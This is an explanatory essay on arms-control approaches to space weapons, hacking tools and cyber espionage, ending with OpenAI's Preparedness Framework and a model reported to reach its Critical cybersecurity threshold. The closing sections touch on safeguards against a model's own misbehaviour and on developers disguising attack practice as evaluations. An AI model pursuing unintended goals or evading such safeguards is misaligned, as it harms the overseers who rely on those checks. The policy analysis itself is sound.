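China had done that in January 2007, thirteen months before it presented the draft. The United States destroyed one of its own satellites about a week after the presentation, saying that the satellite's fuel endangered people on the ground. The Stimson Center's *Russia and China Propose Treaty Banning Space Weapons* pointed out that the proposed treaty would not have prohibited the American operation, or similar ones by Russia and China.

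### When a satellite becomes a weapon

Negotiators had already failed once to define an anti-satellite weapon. According to the New Paradigms Forum's *Arms Control in Outer Space*, American and Soviet negotiators struggled with technical definitions in 1978 and 1979, and Moscow's demand that any agreement cover the American space shuttle also hampered the talks. The shuttle was a civilian vehicle, but it could approach a satellite, seize it with a robotic arm and carry it back to Earth.

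The 2014 draft counts an object in space as a weapon if somebody "produced or converted" it to destroy, damage or disrupt other objects in space or on Earth, or to harm people. This is a purpose test, like the one for toxic chemicals. *Space security governance* (Raju, 2026) gives the example of a spacecraft whose robotic arm for removing debris could also disable an adversary's satellite. Under the draft, the spacecraft would be lawful until someone converted it for that use.

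Converting a satellite into a weapon might take only a new command from the ground. Even without a robotic arm, any satellite that can change its orbit might ram another. If reprogramming counts as conversion, a single command could turn nearly every manoeuvring satellite into a banned weapon. If only a physical change counts, a state could legally keep a fleet of debris removers ready to attack. Su thinks that banning conversion and hostile use is probably the best that law can do, and compares the problem to how the law punishes drivers who kill with cars without banning cars.

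Radar can show that spacecraft moved close together but not why, and officials describe such manoeuvres in very different ways. In March 2025 some American officials accused China of practising "dogfighting" in orbit after five of its spacecraft manoeuvred near one another. Raju rejects the label because all five were Chinese and nothing showed that China was preparing for combat. In September an American satellite approached a British military one, reportedly to inspect it, and both governments called the operation a success.

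### Why critics call the draft unverifiable

The 2008 draft left verification to a possible later protocol. The 2014 version acknowledged that the parties would need to verify compliance, but again did not specify how. The United States rejected an agreement on those terms. It also argued that existing technology could not effectively verify a ban on weapons in orbit, whatever the protocol contained.

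China and Russia agreed that verification would be hard, but argued that states should not wait for a perfect method before agreeing on the ban. Liu, in slides defending the draft, argued that a treaty can do without verification, as the Outer Space Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention do. But the Soviet Union secretly violated the Biological Weapons Convention for about twenty years, which undermines the argument.

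Liu also described the draft as "banning the behaviors rather than the weapon itself". This is defensible in one sense, because putting something into orbit is an act, and other states can track what reaches orbit. But the draft forbids the act only if the object is a weapon, so an observer still has to know what the object is for. Su doubts that anyone could reliably verify an object's purpose, since states register their launches poorly and would probably refuse inspectors access to secret spacecraft.

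At a 2014 session, Russia invited its critics to propose specific changes or a written alternative (UN Geneva, 2014). The United States did neither, but the European Union was already promoting a different kind of text.

### The European code of conduct

The EU published its first draft of the code in 2008 and its last in March 2014. The code was voluntary and did not define a weapon. Its central clause asked states not to damage or destroy objects in space, "directly or indirectly". It made exceptions for urgent safety reasons, reducing debris and force that the UN Charter permits.

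Because the clause covered a state's own satellites as well as others', it would have discouraged the Chinese and American operations of 2007 and 2008, but it would not have stopped a state from placing weapons in orbit. Su sees this as a serious imbalance. Russia and China valued ground-launched missiles partly as an answer to American missile defences in space, and the code would have restricted the missiles while allowing the defences.

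The United States supported the idea of a code from 2012, but that support didn't last. Critics there feared that the code would restrict US military freedom, and missile defence was again a concern. Other governments objected that the EU had written the text among its own members before consulting them, and had done so outside the UN. The effort collapsed in 2015.

Britain brought the approach into the UN in 2020 with General Assembly resolution 75/36, which asked states to report which activities they considered "responsible, irresponsible or threatening". The Assembly adopted it by 164 votes to 12, with 6 abstentions. West and Azcárate Ortega found that almost every state that replied mentioned debris. A second resolution in 2021 passed by 150 to 8, with 7 abstentions, and set up a working group to recommend rules of behaviour.

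### The 2022 pledge

In November 2021 Russia destroyed an old Soviet satellite with a missile, creating more than 1,500 pieces of debris large enough to track. The crew of the International Space Station, which included two Russians, sheltered in their return capsules. On 18 April 2022 the United States pledged not to conduct destructive tests of "direct-ascent" anti-satellite missiles, which fly from the Earth straight to their target, and invited other states to do the same.

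In December the General Assembly called on all states to make that commitment, by 155 votes to 9, with 9 abstentions. Russia and China voted against, and India abstained. By the end of 2023, 37 states had made the pledge, including Britain, Japan, Canada and every member of the EU. Only four countries had destroyed a satellite with a missile, and the United States was the only one of them to make the pledge.

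The three main proposals would therefore treat the same acts quite differently.

| Act | Draft treaty of 2014 | European code | 2022 pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building an orbital weapon and storing it on Earth | No violation | No violation | No violation |
| Placing a missile interceptor in orbit | Violation | No violation | No violation |
| Destroying one's own satellite with a ground-launched missile, as a test | Probably no violation | Violation | Violation |
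| Firing a missile close past a satellite without hitting it | Probably no violation | No violation | No violation |

The pledge is much narrower than the treaty, but states can check it without inspectors.

### How debris gives a test away

A satellite in low orbit moves at about 27,000 kilometres an hour. At that speed one kilogram of metal carries as much energy as nearly seven kilograms of TNT, so a direct hit breaks a satellite into thousands of pieces. Operators on the ground can track each of the larger fragments separately by radar.

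Tracking also shows when and where the collision happened, because an object in orbit keeps returning to the point where that orbit began. A satellite 500 kilometres up circles the Earth in about 95 minutes. If a missile hits it and speeds up a fragment by 100 metres a second, the fragment's new orbit takes nearly four minutes longer, so within two days it is a whole lap behind. The other fragments drift ahead or behind in the same way until they ring the planet, but at first their paths still cross near the site of the collision. An operator who has measured enough of those paths can calculate backwards to the place and the approximate minute. Air drag and the uneven pull of the Earth's gravity later blur the pattern.

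Identifying the state responsible is also fairly easy. Every state that has destroyed a satellite in a test has used its own, and other states know whose satellite it was. Early-warning satellites can detect the missile's heat and show where it was launched. Debris can also remain as evidence, since it stays in orbit for decades above about 800 kilometres and for centuries above 1,000. Much of the wreckage from the Chinese test at roughly 860 kilometres is still there. The victim of a cyberattack, by contrast, may need months to work out who was responsible.

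Debris also threatens uninvolved countries, since a fragment can destroy their weather satellites. This helps explain why many states without space weapons voted for the resolutions on behaviour.

Tracking debris cannot detect a test in which the weapon hits nothing. In 1959 an American missile launched from a bomber passed within about four miles of the satellite Explorer 6, which showed that interception was possible but created no debris. A miss counted as a test under the 1978 definition of testing "in an ABM mode", but the 2022 pledge covers only destructive tests. Lasers that dazzle a satellite's cameras and transmitters that jam its signals also leave no debris to track.

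### What each side has to lose

Supporters of behaviour rules argue that the draft treaty would ban weapons nobody can identify while permitting the missiles that have destroyed satellites. The United States has a particular interest in this argument because it operated nearly half of the satellites in orbit when Su wrote in 2015, and therefore stood to lose the most from a ground-launched attack. States can also adopt a pledge about tests without revealing secret hardware, and they can do so at once instead of waiting for a consensus in Geneva.

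Russia and China object that such a pledge does not limit arsenals. Under the pledge, a state may still build the missile, deploy it and use it in war. The pledge also restricts a country less if it has already finished its tests. The United States destroyed satellites in 1985 and 2008, the second time with a modified missile-defence interceptor, a type it can continue testing against ballistic targets without breaking the pledge. A country new to these weapons would join without that experience.

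The same criticism applies to Russia and China, whose draft would restrict American interceptors in orbit but not the ground-launched missiles that both countries have tested. Reitmann (2025), in *A Results-Oriented and Form-Flexible Approach to PAROS*, concludes that national interests have shaped both positions, and that signing up to either side's initiative has become at least as much a question of political allegiance as of space security. (PAROS is the UN's term for the "prevention of an arms race in outer space".)

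A stronger argument for the ban on objects is that a rule about use may come too late. If a state already has weapons in orbit, its rivals could lose their warning satellites at the start of a war, so they would have reason to strike first or deploy orbital weapons themselves. The draft treaty would at least try to prevent that situation. Its supporters can fairly answer the American demand for verification by pointing out that a ban with some undetected violations might still leave fewer weapons in orbit than no ban.

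### Golden Dome and the merged talks

In January 2025 President Trump ordered a missile-defence system for the whole United States, now named Golden Dome, which is to include interceptors based in space. Raju notes that if the United States deploys them, it will be the first state to openly place weapons in orbit. Trump put the cost at $175 billion, while independent estimates ran from $161 billion to $542 billion. Many experts doubt that space-based interceptors would work reliably.

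Putting Golden Dome's interceptors in orbit would violate the Russian and Chinese draft but not the American pledge of 2022. An interceptor able to hit a missile might also be able to hit a satellite. Raju therefore expects other governments to see the system as a possible anti-satellite weapon, and this perception could undermine the talks on responsible behaviour that American allies have led. Of those allies, only Canada, which discussed joining, took a public position on the plan in 2025.

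The plan could also release Russia from its 2004 pledge not to be the first to deploy weapons in outer space. Several other states later made the same pledge. Su regards these declarations as legally binding, but they lapse once another state deploys such weapons. In 2025 a Russian official warned that Russia might also have to abandon limits on its nuclear and missile arsenals. It is unclear how much weight to give this warning, since Russia and China were already modernising their nuclear forces.

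The UN talks have produced no rule to fill the gap. The United States rejected a 2019 expert report that it thought was too close to a treaty, and Russia blocked the 2023 report of the working group on behaviour. The General Assembly then approved two new working groups, one for each approach, but merged them after a proposal led by Brazil and Egypt. The merged group's mandate runs until 2028. It spent its first session, in April 2025, arguing about procedure and adopted an agenda only in July, with separate tracks for binding and voluntary rules. Its next session was due in July 2026.

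Later in 2025 the United States and Israel were the only states to vote against the General Assembly's annual resolution on an arms race in space. The Americans objected to its mention of the Russian and Chinese draft.

Several proposals would combine a ban on objects with limits on behaviour. Su suggested adding a ban on destructive tests of ground-launched missiles to the draft treaty, which would have met the main American objection about scope. China and Russia had already acknowledged that a separate provision on anti-satellite weapons could be added. Reitmann thinks states could make the test pledge binding without waiting for agreement on everything else.

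*Unlocking Progress on PAROS* (Reitmann, 2025) describes a workshop that applied the same idea to satellites that approach one another. States would announce planned rendezvous, say how close a foreign satellite can come before they consider it a threat, and promise not to dock with foreign satellites without permission. They could later include the successful measures in a treaty. None of this would require them to decide whether a satellite with a robotic arm is a weapon.

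### How a ban on tests limits a weapon

A ban on testing anti-satellite weapons forbids an act but also restricts what a state can build. Engineers who have never hit a satellite can't be sure that their guidance system will work against one, so a general can't rely on it. Su argues that without tests, ground-launched anti-satellite weapons are usually too immature to deploy. The ban should therefore restrict countries that have never tested more than the four that have.

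Nuclear weapons offer an encouraging precedent. American nuclear tests at high altitude in 1962 disabled at least six satellites, including British and Soviet ones. The next year the three governments banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where they could detect violations from a distance. The ban on placing nuclear weapons in orbit followed in 1967. But the 1963 treaty still allowed underground tests, because the parties could not agree on inspections. They kept developing new warheads through underground tests, so the treaty slowed only the development that depended on the tests it banned.

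It is too early to tell whether the 2022 pledge has slowed destructive testing. No state destroyed a satellite in a missile test between November 2021 and the end of 2025, but eleven years also passed without one between the American operation of 2008 and an Indian test in 2019, when there was no pledge.

A test ban for AI attack agents would face the problem of underground testing. A developer can let an agent attack a practice network thousands of times inside its own data centre, and may learn most of what it needs there. If the ban covered only tests that reached other people's systems, the owners of those systems could sometimes detect violations, but the developer would lose little by complying. Banning private practice too would slow development much more, but outsiders would need access to the data centre to check compliance. It would also stop evaluators from finding out what a new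 model can do, unless the drafters exempted them. With that exemption, a developer could claim that its own practice runs were evaluations.

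## Hacking tools and hacking: the 2013 export controls and the 2015 US–China pledge

Governments have tried both kinds of rule on hacking. In December 2013, the members of an export-control group agreed to restrict sales of equipment for secretly breaking into computers. In September 2015, the American and Chinese presidents promised that their governments would not hack companies to help their own firms compete. Neither rule was about AI, and restricting sales is milder than banning possession. But these rules are the closest governments have come to testing the two approaches on the kind of software an AI agreement would have to cover.

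### Licences for the equipment behind spyware

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a voluntary group of 42 states that agree on lists of weapons and dual-use goods. Each member then requires its companies to get a licence before exporting anything on the lists. The group replaced COCOM, a Cold War committee whose 17 members could veto one another's sales to the Soviet bloc. Wassenaar has no vetoes or penalties. According to the Stimson Center's *Reimagining Cyber Arms Control*, a member that licenses a sensitive export after another member has refused an essentially identical one only has to tell the others within 60 days.

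The members had tried to control security software once before. In 1998 they restricted exports of "strong" encryption, the scrambling that keeps messages and payments private, measuring strength by key length. This was an unusually clear threshold because anyone can count the length of a key, but the rule still didn't last. Researchers had shown that much of the weaker encryption was insecure (Ruohonen and Kimppa, 2019, *Updating the Wassenaar Debate Once Again*). The European Union dropped its internal controls in 2000, and the United States soon loosened its own.

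The 2013 export controls grew out of concern about spyware. During the Arab uprisings of 2011, activists and journalists found that European companies had supplied surveillance systems to governments that jailed their critics. Protesters who entered an Egyptian state security building found a sales offer for FinFisher, a product that covertly installs spyware on a target's computer. Britain proposed a control on intrusion software, as Export Law Blog reported, and France proposed one on systems that monitor internet traffic. Just Security names FinFisher as an example of what the drafters wanted to stop.

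The definition of "intrusion software" has two parts. The software must be specially designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools, such as antivirus programs, or to defeat a device's protective measures. It must also either extract or alter data, or change a program's normal execution path so that it runs instructions from outside.

The 2013 controls require a licence to export systems and programs specially designed to create, deliver, operate or communicate with intrusion software, and the technology for developing such software. A company selling spyware to a police force, for example, needs a licence to export the program that builds a copy for each target, the means of getting it onto the target's device, and the console for reading what it sends back. The intrusion software itself needs no licence. According to a presentation on the Wassenaar Arrangement, this is because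 every instance is different and every infected device could become an export violation. If the software were controlled, a journalist who flew abroad with spyware on her phone would have exported a controlled item.

### Why security researchers objected

The second part of the definition also describes an exploit, a piece of code that uses a flaw to make a program do something its owner never intended. Spyware companies need exploits to break into devices, but defenders write them too. Ruohonen and Kimppa point out that a vulnerability is a kind of bug, and that a working exploit is the best proof that the bug matters.

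Suppose a researcher in Chicago finds a flaw in a program made by a German company. She writes an exploit that gets past the program's protections and sends it to the company with an explanation. The exploit is intrusion software, which needs no licence, but the explanation could count as technology for developing intrusion software, which does need one. If her government applied the rule strictly, she would need a licence before she could warn the company. The lists exempt whatever is already public, so she could instead post everything online without a licence, where attackers would see it too.

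The rule also affected penetration testers, whom companies hire to break into their networks and report the weak points. Their commercial tools build exploits, deliver them and control the machines they reach, just as a spyware console does. Because the drafters defined the equipment by what it does, the rule covered both kinds of tool. Access Now, a digital rights group, called the controls "controversial and poorly understood", partly because the definition of intrusion software appears separately from the controls that rely on it.

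European governments began applying the controls with little public argument. The dispute began in May 2015, when the US Commerce Department published a draft rule to add them to its own control list, as the Export Compliance Training Institute describes. Under the draft, exports to every destination except Canada would need a licence, and the department would generally refuse licences for products with "zero-day" exploits, which use flaws that the software's maker doesn't know about. Security firms with offices in several countries feared they would need licences to share data among their own staff.

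The department received nearly 300 comments, mostly hostile, and said within about two months that it would withdraw and rewrite the draft. The Stimson Center blames part of the failure on poor consultation with researchers and possibly on poor coordination between the officials who negotiated the controls and those who had to apply them.

The United States then asked the other members to change the text. In 2016 and 2017 they narrowed the description of the equipment and exempted technology shared for "vulnerability disclosure" or "cyber incident response". The Stimson Center describes these exemptions as based on the user's intent. They also depend on who receives the information, since both terms refer to sharing it with those responsible for fixing the flaw or handling the attack. Officials can check a recipient much more easily than a motive, so the exemptions use the recipient as a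 proxy for purpose, much as the rules on toxic chemicals use quantity.

The American rule took effect in March 2022, more than eight years after the original agreement. It includes an exemption that lets companies export to most customers without applying for a licence. The exemption is narrower for government customers in countries the US considers a concern. It also depends on how the product will be used, and does not apply if the exporter knows, or has reason to know, that somebody will use it against a computer system without the owner's permission.

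### Did the controls reduce the spyware trade?

The evidence is thin, partly because there is no reliable count of spyware sales before 2013 to compare with later ones. The Stimson Center mentions a doctoral thesis that used arms import data and found that Wassenaar had little effect on build-ups of conventional weapons, but that is weak evidence about spyware.

The controls could hurt a company. In 2016 Italy revoked the general export licence of Hacking Team, a Milan spyware firm, so the firm needed separate approval for each sale outside the European Union. Hacking Team was already in trouble because an intruder had published its emails and source code in 2015. It was sold in 2019.

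The German case is clearer. Germany said it had approved no exports of such software since 2015, yet in 2017 researchers found FinFisher spyware on a website aimed at supporters of the Turkish opposition. Campaign groups complained to prosecutors, police searched its maker's offices in 2020, and the company filed for insolvency in 2022. The next year Munich prosecutors charged four former managers with selling surveillance software to Turkey without a licence. Without the licensing rule, prosecutors would have had much less to charge the managers with.

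Other suppliers kept selling, including the Israeli firm NSO Group, which sold its Pegasus spyware to governments that used it against journalists and dissidents. Israel isn't a member of the Wassenaar Arrangement, but its law automatically adopts the arrangement's control lists, and its defence ministry licensed the sales. A licensing system stops only the exports that the licensing government wants to stop. According to an inventory by the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, at least 74 governments bought commercial spyware or digital forensics tools between 2011 and 2023.

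The Stimson Center notes that Wassenaar decisions rest on national security and not on human rights, which the European Union added to its export rules in 2021. The United States blacklisted NSO that year, and in 2023 it barred its agencies from using commercial spyware that threatens national security. The Wassenaar lists have become harder to update because members decide by consensus and Russia, a founding member, has blocked proposals. Experts doubted that a 2024 Swiss proposal to add another surveillance tool would pass.

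### A promise about theft

On 25 September 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping promised that their governments would not steal intellectual property by hacking, or "knowingly support" such theft, to give their own companies a competitive advantage. A breach requires a theft, a government that carried it out or knowingly helped, and a commercial purpose.

The third condition leaves ordinary spying lawful. Hackers whom American officials linked to China had recently copied records on more than 21 million people from the US government's personnel office. The pledge would not have forbidden that theft, and Washington didn't want it to, since its own agencies collect the same kind of information. The United States asked China to accept a distinction that Chinese officials had not previously made in public, between spying for the state and spying for business.

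The United States had put pressure on China before the pledge. In May 2014 American prosecutors charged five Chinese army officers with stealing from American companies, the first such charges against another government's personnel. In April 2015 Obama authorised sanctions on foreign hackers, and in the weeks before Xi's visit newspapers reported that his administration was preparing to impose them on Chinese companies.

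### What FireEye counted

Nine months later the American security company FireEye examined whether anything had changed. Its report *Redline Drawn* (2016) covers 72 groups that the company believed were based in China or otherwise served Chinese interests. It counted 262 break-ins by these groups into victims' networks between early 2013 and mid-2016. Of these, 182 involved American organisations, and the other 80 were spread over 25 countries.

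The number active each month fell from more than 70 in April 2014 to 40 in July 2015 and fewer than five in May 2016, according to Dark Reading's *China Still Successfully Hacking US, But Less*. Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) reported a 90 percent fall in two years and said that China appeared to be keeping its word.

FireEye was more cautious, stressing that the decline began in the middle of 2014, more than a year before the pledge, and describing the agreement as "one point amongst dramatic changes". It attributed the decline to Xi's reorganisation of the armed forces, public exposure of Chinese hacking and pressure from the American government. Xi was also cracking down on officials who used state resources for their own ends, which may have stopped some army hackers from stealing secrets on the side.

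The three figures don't rule out a larger effect. Between April 2014 and July 2015 the count fell by about two a month. Over the next ten months it fell by about three and a half a month, from a lower starting point. The faster fall began around the time the sanctions threat was growing and continued after the pledge. The effects of the threat and the pledge are hard to separate, since China made the pledge partly to avoid the sanctions.

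The last few months of the series are also less reliable, because FireEye could count only the intrusions it had found. Its consulting arm, Mandiant, reported that a typical victim in 2015 took nearly five months to discover an intruder, so some intrusions from the spring of 2016 would have been missing from the count in June. The data also came mostly from FireEye's customers, though the company believed the data gave a reasonable picture.

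Some of the hackers may have changed targets. NDTV quoted a researcher at the Russian security firm Kaspersky who had seen a flurry of new spying against Russian agencies and technology firms, and against targets in India, Japan and South Korea. Others may have become harder to detect. Recorded Future (2023), another security company, reported that Chinese state hackers had become stealthier, using large networks of hijacked machines to hide their origin. It attributed the shift to military restructuring and new Chinese rules on software flaws, as well as to exposure by Western governments and researchers. If exposure led the groups to hide better, a fall in detected intrusions would overstate any fall in actual hacking.

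### Judging the pledge without inspectors

The two governments agreed to hold regular ministerial talks on cybercrime and to set up a hotline, but the pledge created no inspectors and no body to rule on complaints. Evidence about compliance came instead from victims, security companies and intelligence agencies.

To make such a judgement, FireEye's investigators begin inside a breached network and record the intruder's tools, servers and working hours, along with slips such as language settings left in malware. They compare these details with earlier cases and gradually conclude that the same group was behind several of them. Finally, they look at what the group stole and ask who would want it. FireEye said it never finds a "smoking gun", and that an intruder can plant false clues.

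This can establish fairly well that a group works from China, but proving a breach of the pledge also requires evidence of the Chinese government's role. FireEye's 72 groups included soldiers, contractors, patriotic volunteers and criminals, and the company often couldn't tell how far the government directed them. In November 2017 American prosecutors charged three men linked to a Chinese security firm with hacking companies including Siemens. Some of the hacking took place after the pledge, but the indictment did not accuse the Chinese government of ordering it, so the case did not establish a breach.

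Commercial purpose is even harder to establish. One group collected files from an American technology company on navigation software, which is useful to both armies and manufacturers. FireEye concluded that nobody could be sure whether this was military or commercial spying without seeing what happened to the data afterwards. In many cases it never saw any data leave. Between September 2015 and June 2016 it found 13 Chinese groups inside corporate networks in the United States, Europe and Japan, but several had only collected passwords and installed hidden ways back in. The pledge forbids theft, so it is unclear whether intrusions like these broke it.

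By late 2018 the American government had decided that China was breaking the promise. Rob Joyce of the National Security Agency said so in November, while crediting the agreement with an earlier drop in attacks. In December prosecutors charged two men with working alongside a bureau of China's Ministry of State Security to steal from dozens of companies. Part of their campaign, which ran into 2018, targeted firms that manage other companies' computer systems, giving the hackers a route to those companies. Britain and several other allies supported the accusation, and China denied it.

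The consequences were modest. China does not extradite its citizens, so the accused men faced little risk at home. The Trump administration based its tariffs that year partly on a finding that China was hacking American companies, but the tariffs also punished many other trade practices, so they gave China no clear reason to start keeping this promise again.

The pledge appears to have coincided with perhaps two years of better behaviour, supported by a threat that the United States was then prepared to carry out. That was more than sceptics predicted in 2015, but the theft resumed, or became visible again, once relations worsened.

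### Access planted in advance

Neither rule covers a hacker who breaks into a foreign power company and waits. In May 2023 Microsoft announced that it had found a Chinese state group, which it named Volt Typhoon, in critical infrastructure networks in Guam and elsewhere in the United States. In February 2024 American agencies and their allies reported that the group had entered communications, energy, transport and water systems, and had kept access to some of them for at least five years. One victim was a small electricity and water utility in Littleton, Massachusetts, where the intruders stayed for more than 300 days.

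The agencies concluded that the group was preparing to disrupt these services in a crisis or war, though it is not known to have done so. China denies involvement, but American officials later told reporters that Chinese counterparts had indirectly acknowledged the campaign at a private meeting.

The table applies both rules to Volt Typhoon's behaviour and to some simpler cases.

| Act | 2013 export controls | 2015 pledge |
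|---|---|---|
| A company sells a spyware system to a foreign police force | Needs a licence | Not covered |
| A government builds the same system for its own spies | Not covered | Not covered |
| The spies copy a foreign firm's turbine designs for a manufacturer at home | Not covered | Breach |
| They copy plans for a fighter aircraft for their own air force | Not covered | Probably not covered |
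| They leave hidden access in a foreign water utility | Not covered | Not covered |

Stricter controls on tools would not have helped much either. Volt Typhoon mostly used real employees' passwords and the administrative programs already installed on victims' computers, a practice known as "living off the land". An inspector searching the group's offices for specialised attack software might have found very little.

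Other conduct rules have the same gap. In 2015 a UN expert group agreed on eleven voluntary norms for states in cyberspace, including one against intentionally damaging another state's critical infrastructure. Hidden access is a form of latent capability that does no damage until someone uses it, and its breakout time may be only as long as it takes to send a command.

A rule could instead forbid planting access in a network for a later attack, as the Outer Space Treaty forbids placing nuclear weapons in orbit. But spying also starts with gaining access. *Why Are There No Cyber Arms Control Agreements?* (Borghard and Lonergan, 2018) warns that a government that finds an intruder may be unable to tell espionage from preparation for an attack. The American agencies had to infer Volt Typhoon's purpose, largely from its choice of targets, since a water utility holds few secrets worth years of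 effort.

Drafters could build on that inference by using location as a proxy for purpose, as the ABM Treaty did with radars. They could ban any hidden access to the systems that run power, water or hospitals, whatever the intruder's aim. Such a rule would forbid some access meant only for spying, and victims would still have to find it and trace it. The United States would also have to comply. American officials told reporters in 2019 that its military had placed potentially disruptive code in Russia's power grid, though President Trump called the report untrue.

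### The argument over banning cyber weapons

Most scholars who have written on cyber arms control doubt that states can limit the tools. In *Can Cyberwarfare Be Regulated?*, published by Project Syndicate, the political scientist Joseph Nye argued that the same program can be legitimate or malicious depending on its user's intent, so nobody could verify a traditional arms-control treaty. He thought governments might still agree to spare certain civilian targets.

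Borghard and Lonergan give four reasons for the absence of treaties:

- Governments can't measure each other's strength, because nobody can count weapons that their owners can copy or rebuild. Many also work only against one particular target.
- Techniques change so quickly that an agreement might be out of date before anyone signed it.
- Inspectors would have to see all of a government's networks, since people can write malicious software almost anywhere. The access would show them how to break in.
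- Enforcement is difficult, because a state that detects a violation has to convince the other parties of it and find a proportionate response, perhaps long afterwards.

Their most damaging point against an ability clause is about inspection. Satellites could verify missile treaties without touching the other side's missiles. Inspecting hacking tools would mean hacking into the other government's networks, which might start the conflict the treaty was meant to prevent. But a rule on use is just as hard to enforce. The two authors recommend smaller measures to build trust, such as better communication between rivals.

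German researchers interviewed experts on the same question for *Challenges for Cyber Arms Control* (Reinhold, Pleil and Reuter, 2023). In an appendix, one expert sums up the preferred approach as "behavioral regulation, not technology regulation". Another points out that a chemical weapons programme needs factories and hundreds or thousands of tonnes of material, while a cyber programme "could literally be one laptop". In *Don't sanction cyberweapons — sanction how they're used* (Pleil, 2024), written for a general audience, Helene Pleil argues that governments can't ban USB sticks or computers the way they can ban landmines. She would ban malicious acts and rely on attribution, which she considers increasingly feasible.

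The expert who favoured regulating behaviour cited the chemical weapons ban as a model, arguing that it punishes use of the instrument and not the instrument itself. That description fits the Geneva Protocol better than the 1993 convention, whose purpose test also applies to possessing a chemical. The interviewees disagreed on whether a purpose test could work for software. One couldn't see how cyber prohibitions could work any other way, while another thought the test useless unless investigators could identify the people behind an attack.

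Pleil also admits that a rule on behaviour is not a solution by itself. States often violate the eleven UN norms, and she wants to make the norms more binding. In *More security in cyber space*, a 2017 paper for the German government's security academy, Paul-Jasper Dittrich and Björn Boening blame the lack of agreements partly on the nature of networks and partly on some leading states, which have little interest in changing things.

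Supporters of a binding convention think these objections prove too much. They would not try to limit possession of cyberweapons. During the Cold War each side needed to know how many missiles the other had, because one nuclear strike could do irreparable damage and might destroy the victim's means of reply. A cyberattack is unlikely to do either. States can therefore leave each other's cyber arsenals alone and focus on finding out who carried out an attack after it happens, which is slow and expensive but often possible for major attacks.

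A treaty could ban the first use of cyber weapons, or any use against listed targets. It could also create a shared body to investigate attacks, modeled on the monitoring network planned for the 1996 nuclear test ban treaty, in which more than 300 stations collect data for all members. Poorer states would gain forensic skills they can't afford, and an accusation from a neutral body would be more convincing than one from Washington or Beijing. The treaty would specify which penalties were allowed, so that a victim could respond without seeming to escalate.

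Both camps mostly favour limiting use over limiting possession, but they disagree about whether states would accept and enforce binding limits on use. The weakest assumption made by supporters of binding limits is that attackers go unpunished mainly because of doubt about who did it. Iraq escaped sanctions for its gas attacks even after admitting them. The supporters also assume that the victim of an attack could recover and respond, which is less certain if the attacker already has access to the victim's power, water and communications.

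### Is a rule on tools impossible?

The export controls are a useful test of the sceptics' view, because they are a rule on hacking tools that governments wrote and enforced. As the sceptics expected, the members' first definition was flawed, but angry researchers showed them where it was wrong, and they corrected the worst errors within four years. The American rule that followed has not stopped security firms from working across borders. The definition survived because the drafters combined a technical description with questions about who receives the product and what they will do with it.

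The argument that code costs nothing to copy was also incomplete, because a government that bought FinFisher needed the console, training, updates and a supply of new exploits. It therefore depended on a company with staff, an address and a bank account. Just Security notes that the drafters tried to separate surveillance products from exploits because the products require a large investment of time and extensive supporting software. Since customers depended on the company, officials could license its business and, in Munich, charge its managers.

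The controls achieved much less against governments. They do not require any state to give up its tools, declare them or stop writing more. They have not visibly shrunk the market, and members could still approve sales. The Wassenaar record is weak evidence about a ban on possession, because no one has tried one. It does show that "we can't define a cyber weapon" is not a sufficient reason to give up on regulating the trade.

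The Stimson Center prefers rules on behaviour, but it also thinks Wassenaar may be worth pursuing against commercial spyware. It suggests borrowing from the Arms Trade Treaty of 2013, which limits the supply of weapons according to what the buyer is likely to do with them. The treaty bans a sale if the exporting state knows that the buyer would use the weapons for war crimes, and requires a risk assessment for other sales. Its record is also mixed, as some members kept arming Saudi Arabia during the war in Yemen.

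The Wassenaar controls cover software "specially designed or modified" to generate, control or deliver intrusion software. They would probably cover an AI model trained specifically for attacks but not a general coding model with the same skills. A rule modelled on the blinding-laser ban would probably have the same gap.

The exemption for public material would matter even more. Some developers release open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter. Under the existing lists, a developer that released a specialised attack model with open weights could argue that it was already public and needed no licence, while one that sold the same model privately to a single foreign bank would have to apply for one. Publishing an exploit at least lets defenders repair the flaw it uses. Publishing an attack model also helps defenders, but no single repair would make the model useless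 to attackers.

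## GPT-6 Astra: a capability limit that was reached

Export officials never had to decide how good at hacking a program must be before it needs a licence, but AI developers have had to make a similar decision. Their safety policies contain the only capability thresholds for AI cyberattacks that anyone has applied in practice. In September 2026, OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, announced that its model GPT-6 Astra had crossed the company's highest threshold.

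OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is meant to address harms on the scale of thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. It sets two levels for cybersecurity, and a model reaches a level by meeting either of two conditions.

| Level | What the model can do | What OpenAI undertakes to do |
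|---|---|---|
| High | Automate whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets", or automate the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws | Apply strict security controls, guard against misuse before outside release, and guard against the model's own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use |
| Critical | Find and build working zero-day exploits of every severity for "many hardened real-world critical systems", with no human help, or "devise and execute end-to-end novel strategies" for attacking hardened targets, given only a general goal | "Halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard |

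The second Critical condition is close to the ability clause, but it also requires that the target be hardened, meaning well protected, and that the strategy be new.

OpenAI judges what a model is "able" to do, and therefore its level, by testing a version that almost never refuses, with the best tools available. Its evaluators treat the result as a lower bound on what users might get out of the model. Managers then decide whether the model may go ahead with its safeguards on.

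The halt at Critical lasts only until OpenAI has specified good enough safeguards. The first version of the framework, published in December 2023, came closer to a ban. OpenAI scored each model again after adding safeguards, and could develop it further only if the second score was High or lower. The 2025 version has no such ceiling. Instead, OpenAI asks whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and its list of changes includes the principle that "reducing risk generally does not require reducing capability".

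A group of OpenAI leaders recommends what to do about each model, senior management accepts or rejects the advice, and a committee of the board oversees the process. No outsider has a veto. The critical essay *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls the 2025 structure more sensible than the old one but concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because OpenAI never specified how sure it must be that its safeguards work.

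### From High to Critical in seven months

On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. Safety experts soon claimed, according to Fortune (2026), that OpenAI had left out the required safeguards against misalignment, in which a model pursues something its developers did not intend. OpenAI replied that it needed these safeguards only when High cyber skill came "in conjunction with" the ability to work independently for long periods, and that this model had not shown that ability.

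Both sides could cite the framework's text. Its description of the risk includes the phrase "in conjunction with", but the list of duties beside it has no such condition. If states had signed the document, they would have needed a body like the commission that settled the meaning of "in an ABM mode".

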